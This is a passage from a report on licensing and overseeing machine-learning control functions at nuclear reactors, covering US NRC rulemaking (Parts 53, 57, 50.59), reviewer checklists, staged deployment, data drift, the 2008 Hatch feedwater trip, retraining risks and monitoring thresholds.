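This method of checking is harder to apply to a control function. ONR noted that a person can validate a narrow image classifier fairly easily by looking at the same radiograph. The person can return to the radiograph later, and reading it does not change the weld. A control function acts on a plant whose state is already changing, and each action alters the next set of readings. The sandbox therefore gives useful experience in preparing and discussing a case, but no evidence that a case for control would succeed.

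### Part 53 and the American gaps

In October 2024, the NRC published *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, by the Southwest Research Institute. The institute reviewed the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules, for places where AI would not fit. Some guides were written on the assumption that a person would do a task by hand, and guidance on keeping a control room habitable makes little sense if nobody works there. The institute also found gaps in guidance on initial and periodic testing, critical software and training. An applicant can still propose an AI function where there is a gap, but has to negotiate an acceptable method with the NRC, which takes time and makes the result hard to predict.

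The NRC has been writing new rules for new reactors. Part 53, which it announced on 25 March 2026 and published five days later, covers many kinds of reactor and relies more on risk and performance than on prescribed equipment. Congress asked for it in 2019 and set a deadline of the end of 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Part 53 is optional, so developers can still use either of the two older routes, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Mike King, the NRC's executive director of operations, said in Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* that the agency needed a framework less focused on large water-cooled reactors.

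The NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53 distinguished between plants that need human action to deal with an accident and plants that don't. Operators at plants that don't would have worked under a general licence instead of individual ones, and they would have had to be able to shut the reactor down from wherever they were working. That is a sensible minimum for remote operation, since it lets a person stop the reactor even if software does everything else.

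### The proposed Part 57 for microreactors

Part 57, which the NRC proposed on 1 May 2026, goes further. It covers microreactors and other reactors with simple designs and small potential releases. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* summarises the main features, several of which matter for AI.

| Subject | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Remote and autonomous operation | Let applicants include designs and programmes for operating off site or autonomously |
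| Operator licensing and staffing | Adjust qualifications and crew sizes where operators have a reduced role |
| Fitness for duty | Let applicants propose their own programme where safety does not depend on operator action |
| Inspection | Use targeted inspections instead of full-time resident inspectors |
| Changes after approval | Allow more changes without a licence amendment |
| Repeat applications | Keep matters settled in one approval settled for similar reactors |

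The summary does not specify a minimum crew, who must be able to shut the reactor down, or from where. Applicants would need to settle these points before designing an AI function, because they determine whether a person can serve as a safeguard.

The logic resembles the first of Adelard's three claims, that the plant can tolerate the AI's failure, applied to a whole reactor. If a reactor could release very little radioactive material even when badly controlled, its operators matter less to safety, and so does the software that replaces them. This argument is reasonable if the analysis of the worst release does not rely on the same software.

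CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that AI installed at several sites can fail at all of them from a common cause. Suppose 100 identical reactors use the same learned model, and a condition that it handles wrongly arises once in 50 years at each. The error would occur across the fleet twice a year on average. A shared trigger, such as a faulty update, could reach every site on the same day. Reviewers should therefore be slow to treat a learned model as a settled matter because of its first approval.

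Supporters of the NRC's proposed microreactor framework mainly cite speed and scale. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) notes that even Part 53 treats each licence as a separate project, which suits large plants better than portable reactors meant to be built in quantity. King thinks microreactors pose a much lower risk to the public and can have a simpler review. NRC chairman Ho Nieh described the aim as "safety, scale, and speed" in Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026).

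Critics have objected mainly to the rule's pace and to who is setting it. The rule is part of an overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025. At a public meeting on the overhaul, participants questioned whether the NRC was acting independently, and staff replied by restating the agency's authority and process, according to the NRC's summary. "We are not rushing our work," Nieh said, arguing that much of the technical basis had been in development for over a decade, as Power Magazine reported. That defence is stronger for reactor physics than for control systems that use machine learning, which have no comparable record in operating plants.

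Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to issue final rules (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). In March, officials said they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but by September Nieh expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 January 2027 as the planned date for Part 57, and no final version had appeared by early December. The rule that would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without an exemption is due a month later, so the requirement to separate control from protection may also soon become more flexible.

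In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that also affects how much independent scrutiny a new design receives. It lets applicants use test data from reactor programmes run by the Department of Energy or the military. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project itself. A developer could then submit records of an AI function running on a government demonstrator, and reviewers would have to judge how closely the commercial reactor matches the demonstrator.

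The NRC has also proposed cutting back reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews its staff's conclusions. The rule, open for comment until 17 December 2026, would keep only the reviews the law requires, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed writes for investors and welcomes the change as removing a bottleneck. The committee would still review applications for new reactors, as the law requires, but it might never see an AI function added to an existing plant, even though proposals without precedent benefit most from a second group of experts.

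### International guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 publication, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, is more an introduction than a standard. It covers current uses, managing a model from design to retirement, data, explainability and how people interact with AI. In April 2026, ONR reported that a follow-up on safety and security was still in preparation. Until it is published, countries without their own AI guidance have little international material that directly addresses AI functions that control equipment.

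### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can save time by starting with questions that could end the review early. For instance, if a conventional controller works as well as the AI, nobody needs to examine the AI's training data.

| Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| What can the function move, how far, and with whose approval? | The application cannot list every permitted command |
| Could a fixed rule or an existing controller do the job? | Nobody has made the comparison, or the AI does no better |
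| What is the worst command, including during another fault? | It could cause an event that no one has analysed |
| What does the function share with the protection system? | One failure could cause a demand and also disable the trip |
| What do the reliability tests represent? | The tests repeat one another, or the mix of events is a guess |
| Can the owner explain the model and its data without the supplier? | The owner is taking the supplier's word |
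| If people are a safeguard, have crews caught wrong outputs in tests? | The tests used only correct outputs, or only novices |
| Who notices that a person must take over, and how does control go back? | The function can resume control by itself |
| Does the case rely on approval for another plant or task? | Nobody has reassessed the model for this one |
| Which changes would make the evidence out of date? | The owner has no list and no way to detect them |

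The question about handing control back to the AI comes from the joint paper. The three regulators want designers to decide when and how an AI may resume a task after a person has taken it over. This question is easy to overlook because most testing ends once the operator has control.

A "reason to stop" need not lead to rejection, because the owner can often narrow the function until the problem disappears, for example by having it recommend actions to operators instead of taking them. Reviewers should avoid accepting a promise to fix the problem after installation, since by then the owner has spent the money and everyone involved has a reason to find the result acceptable.

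### When reviewers use AI

Safety cases run to thousands of pages, so reviewers have good reason to want help with them. Suppliers already sell AI tools for preparing regulatory filings, and ONR supports internal trials of language models for regulatory work. The NRC is under pressure to cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months, which makes tools that speed up reading more attractive.

Reviewers can develop the same automation bias as operators. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people who assume a machine is correct stop being an effective check on it. They had plant staff in mind, but the same reasoning applies to an inspector who reads a fluent summary of a hazard analysis and moves on. A reviewer who misses a gap may not find out for years, whereas an operator may see the water level fall after a bad decision.

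Suppose a safety case contains ten serious gaps, and a reviewer and an AI tool would each find seven working alone. If their misses are independent, together they would find about nine. If the reviewer only follows up what the tool has flagged, they would find at most seven, so the tool would speed up the review without improving safety. The misses may also overlap if the applicant drafted the case with a similar model, because the reviewing tool may miss the same gaps that the drafting model left.

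Omissions are the main concern, because a summary gives few clues to what the document left out. A hazard analysis can read well even if it never considers a drifting flowmeter. Reviewers can guard against this by listing the faults they expect to see before they open the tool, then reading some of the passages where the tool flagged no problems. They should also be able to defend each conclusion from the original evidence.

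ONR wants everyone from designer to regulator to remain able to challenge an AI system. A regulator could measure that ability by planting errors in copies of old safety cases and having inspectors review them with and without an AI review tool. The test should also include false objections from the tool, because an inspector who accepts all its criticisms relies on it as much as one who accepts all its clearances.

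## Keeping the safety case valid in operation

A safety case describes one version of a model and the plant as it was when engineers collected the evidence. Both can change after approval. The owner therefore has to introduce the AI function slowly enough to find mistakes in the case, then keep checking that the case's claims are still true.

### Four stages of introduction

A function can first run in the background without advising or acting, then advise the operators, then act with their approval, and finally act on its own within limits. The table lists possible requirements at each stage for the feedwater function from the earlier sections.

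| Stage | What the function does | Evidence for moving up | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Records the command it would have sent | A full fuel cycle of records, correct results on past pump faults, and an explanation for every false call | Not applicable; every retrained model starts here |
| Advising | Shows the crew its estimate and suggested command | In simulator tests, crews accept good advice and reject bad advice | Advice that would have caused a trip |
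| Acting with approval | Sends a command once an operator accepts it | The plant responds as forecast to each accepted command | The crew accepts a wrong command, or the plant does not follow the forecast |
| Acting within limits | Changes the flow by up to 1 per cent, and later up to 5 | For the wider limit, a year at 1 per cent without a near miss | Any of the thresholds at the end of this section |

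Silent running is safe, but it leaves two gaps in the evidence. First, it may not encounter any pump faults, because they are rare. If they would cause five trips in ten years, as in the earlier example, there is a 47 per cent chance that none will occur in an 18-month fuel cycle, so engineers have to add recordings of old faults and simulated new ones. Second, silent running can't test a sequence of commands, because the plant never responds to the first one. If the function commands 1 per cent more water and the flow stays the same, its next command is based on readings that would not occur if it controlled the valve. Only a simulator that responds to the commands can test such a sequence before the function acts on the plant.

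ONR says extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. The 1 per cent limit is one such measure. Moving the function up a stage should require a formal decision by people who have read the evidence, but any operator on shift should be able to move it back. Moving back is safe only if the crew can still do the function's work by hand, so they have to keep practising it at every stage.

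### What can make an approved case untrue

Data drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, often begins with the instruments. Deposits can build up in feedwater flowmeters and make them read high. Suppose this error grows by 0.02 per cent of full flow each week. If the safety case requires the model to estimate lost flow to within 0.5 per cent, the drift alone reaches that limit in 25 weeks. After a year, technicians clean the meter and its reading drops by about 1 per cent in a day. The new reading is correct, but a model trained on the drifted readings may mistake the drop for a sign of a failing pump.

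Sometimes readings resemble the training data but mean something different. A healthy new pump may produce the same vibration readings as the old pump did when it was worn. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data would find nothing unusual, so engineers also have to compare the model's estimates with what they find when they inspect the pumps.

A reactor's response changes as its fuel ages and when new fuel is loaded. In a pressurised water reactor, operators gradually reduce the boron in the coolant as the fuel ages, so too much feedwater can cause a larger rise in power. The hazard analysis needs to cover the whole operating cycle, and engineers should check it again for each new core.

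A plant modification can undermine the safety case without affecting the model. If the owner raises the reactor's full power by 5 per cent, the steam generators boil water faster, and water that lasted 24 seconds at full power lasts about 22.9. A wrong cut to the 5 per cent limit would then trip the reactor after about 482 seconds instead of 505. The owner has to redo the calculation to find out that the difference is small.

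Software updates are harder to track because suppliers make them for many customers at once. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more code written by language models, which is another reason to ask suppliers what each update changes. An update can also affect the control system when it is installed on a computer outside that system, as happened at the Hatch plant in Georgia in 2008.

### The Hatch shutdown

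On 7 March 2008, Hatch Unit 2, a boiling water reactor, lost its feedwater at full power and tripped automatically as the water level fell, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008). Two emergency systems started automatically when the level reached 35 inches below the gauge's zero mark. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero, which still left about 90 inches (2.3 metres) of water above the fuel, before the two systems restored it. The flow from one system oscillated until operators took manual control.

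According to the NRC's notice, the cause was still under investigation. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) gives an explanation, citing a report filed with the NRC and a spokeswoman for the plant's parent company. An engineer had updated a business-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The update synchronised data between the two, so when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system as well, which the engineer had not known would happen.

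The water level really did fall, according to the NRC record, contrary to Krebs's claim that the safety systems mistook missing data for a fall. Chatham House, a London think tank, repeats the claim from the same article. More probably, the reset made control equipment interrupt the water supply, and the protection system then responded correctly to the shortage.

The plant failed safely, but the shutdown lasted 48 hours. A security consultant told Krebs that replacement power costs about $1 million a day, which would put the total near $2 million. Every trip also carries a risk because it depends on backup equipment that may not work perfectly, as the oscillating flow shows.

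The company already knew that the two networks could exchange data in both directions but had not yet fixed the problem. It removed the connections afterwards. For an AI function, change control has to cover every computer that can write to its inputs, whichever department owns it. The function should also be able to distinguish a missing reading from a reading of zero.

### Why a small retraining can change behaviour anywhere

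If an engineer corrects one line in a table of rules, the other lines stay the same. A learned model has no separate lines, because the same parameters contribute to its answers for many different inputs. A very simple model shows the effect. Suppose it estimates a pump's lost flow from vibration by fitting a straight line through three records:

| Vibration | Lost flow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent |
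| 1 | 1 per cent |
| 2 | 2 per cent |

The best line is lost flow = vibration. Engineers then add one record of a pump that vibrated at 3 but lost only 1 per cent. The best line through all four records is

lost flow = 0.4 + 0.4 × vibration

The model now estimates a loss of 0.4 per cent for a pump with no vibration, although the new record came from a pump that vibrated heavily. A neural network is more flexible and may fit the new record with less effect on its other estimates, but nobody can tell which estimates have changed by reading its parameters. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effect of changing any but the simplest models in this way, and expects a correction to introduce new errors.

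A better average score can hide those errors. Suppose the old model gets 200 of 10,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 100 wrong. The new model may have corrected 160 of the old errors and added 60 new ones. Operators have learned where the old model fails, so the 60 new failures could surprise them. Developers should list every case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and explain each one that affects safety.

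Retraining on data recorded while the function is operating can teach the new model to ignore the signs of a weak pump. Flow and water level look normal while the function compensates for the pump, and the problem arises if developers label those records "normal". The training data therefore has to include what the function was doing at the time.

### Continuous learning

A model that keeps learning in service could adjust to slow changes, such as a drifting meter, without waiting for engineers. But its owner would have to show that every change it might make to itself is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Test results apply only to the version tested, so if the model updated itself every night, a test programme lasting most of a year would be out of date by the next morning.

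A model that keeps learning during operation could come to treat a leak as normal if the leak grew slowly enough. Two plants that installed identical models would soon have different ones, so neither could rely on the other's experience. If a model caused a trip, investigators might be unable to reproduce its decision unless the plant had saved every version.

Owners can get much of the benefit more safely by collecting data continuously, retraining the software away from the plant, and releasing a fixed version after testing. For a drifting meter, they could let the software adjust a single correction between, say, −0.5 and +0.5 per cent of full flow. Testers can check the function across that whole range in advance.

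### How much to retest

Adelard says that developers who change a model or its data have to repeat all the tests, and usually the whole training process. Even small corrections are therefore slow. But developers do not have to redo the safety case from scratch each time if it relies mainly on equipment around the model, such as a mechanical stop or a separate limiter, because retraining the model does not affect that equipment.

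| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Recalibrated sensor | Run recent data through the model with the old and new calibration, and check that the estimates stay within the accuracy allowance |
| New fuel or plant modification | Recalculate the worst command and the time to a trip, then test the model in the affected conditions |
| New software under the same model | Compare outputs and timing with the old software on stored inputs, and check every connection |
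| Retrained model | Repeat all the model's tests, review newly wrong cases, and run it silently |
| New input, or a new action | Redo the hazard analysis and return to the first stage |

If the retrained model makes a different kind of mistake, the owner also has to repeat the simulator tests with operators, because they may not recognise it. Each time developers adjust a model after seeing its test results, they fit it a little more closely to those tests. An independent team should therefore keep some test cases hidden from the developers, and replace them once the developers have learned the model's results on them.

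### A retrained model under section 50.59

American owners would have to assess a retrained model under section 50.59, which sets eight tests for whether a change needs the NRC's approval. The rule does not mention machine learning, so applying it to retraining is partly a matter of judgement.

The owner first checks whether 10 CFR 50.59 applies. If the NRC approved the original function through a licence amendment that named a particular version of the model, changing the version could need another amendment. The owner then screens the change. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) explains that the rule covers changes to the plant and procedures "as described in the safety analysis report". If that report mentions only "a function that adjusts feedwater by up to 5 per cent", a retrained model may pass with little scrutiny, but including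 the model's version and measured error rates would make a full evaluation more likely. Reviewers should insist on that detail at the first approval, because the owner has an incentive to leave it out.

If the limiter and the trips stay the same, a retrained model should pass the tests about accident consequences and about the limits on the barriers around the fuel. The tests about likelihood are as hard to pass as they were for the original function. Another test, in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, rules out any change that could make important equipment malfunction with a different result from those already analysed. Suppose the old model sometimes cut the flow wrongly, and the new one makes it oscillate. If the original analysis covered every command the limiter allows, including repeated reversals, it already covers oscillation. If it covered only a single wrong cut,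 the owner probably needs an amendment.

Small increases can also add up. The rule compares each change with the updated safety analysis report, which already includes earlier changes. If each retraining raised the rate of wrong commands by 5 per cent, ten retrainings would raise it by 63 per cent, though no single increase looked important. Owners should compare each new version with the first approved version as well as the most recent one.

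Owners who decide they don't need approval must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months (NRC, 2001). A plant that retrained its model every six months could go through four versions between reports.

The equivalent rule for reactors licensed under Part 53, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also asks whether a change causes more than a minimal decrease in defence in depth. This question suits learned models well because a retrained model might start to depend heavily on a sensor that the trip also uses. That would weaken the separation between the model and the trip without changing any accident calculation.

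These rules may change. The NRC has published a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), which would apply to existing plants as well as new ones (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Owners should check the current text before they plan a retraining.

### What to record, and when to reopen the case

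For every command, the plant should record the inputs, the model version, any change the limiter made, what the operator did and how the plant responded. The owner should set thresholds before the function starts acting. If the function crosses a threshold, it moves back a stage while engineers find out which claim in the safety case is no longer true. The thresholds below are examples for the feedwater function.

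| Indicator | What to count | Threshold that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious actions | Commands sent while the pumps were healthy | Three in 12 months, or one that causes a trip |
| Missed events | Pump faults that people or other equipment found first | Two of the last five faults |
| Overrides | Commands that operators rejected or reversed, and whether they were right | The rate doubles in three months, or a crew accepts a command that turns out to be wrong |
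| Near misses | Wrong commands that did not cause a trip | One that used more than half of the 24 seconds' worth of water, or that only one safeguard stopped |
| Time outside the envelope | Hours below 70 per cent power, and whether the function was off | Twice the hours the safety case assumed, or any command sent outside the envelope |

The first threshold shows how an owner might choose a number. Suppose the safety case assumes one spurious action a year, and that one in 20 causes a trip. The function stops being worthwhile at 0.16 added demands a year, by the earlier calculation, which corresponds to 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 spurious actions. If these occur at random at an average rate of m a year, the chance of at least three in a year is

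1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

With a threshold of three, the chance of reopening the case in a given year is 8 per cent for a function that keeps to its assumed rate and 62 per cent for one at 3.2 a year. A threshold of two raises these figures to 26 and 83 per cent, and a threshold of four lowers them to 2 and 40 per cent. The owner should lean towards a lower threshold, because reopening the case costs much less than a series of trips.

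INL's *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants 1988–2008* (2009) gives an average of 0.11 losses of feedwater per reactor per year over that period. The yearly rate fell from 0.28 in 1988 to 0.05 in 2008. These figures are old, but they suggest that a function at its break-even point of 0.16 would cause about three times as many demands as losses of feedwater did in 2008.

Missed events are hardest to count because a missed fault sets off no alarm. Someone has to search maintenance records and pump inspections for faults the function should have found. Overrides need the same follow-up, since a low override rate can mean either that the function is usually right or that crews have stopped checking it. Where several plants use the same model, each should tell the others as soon as it reopens its safety case.
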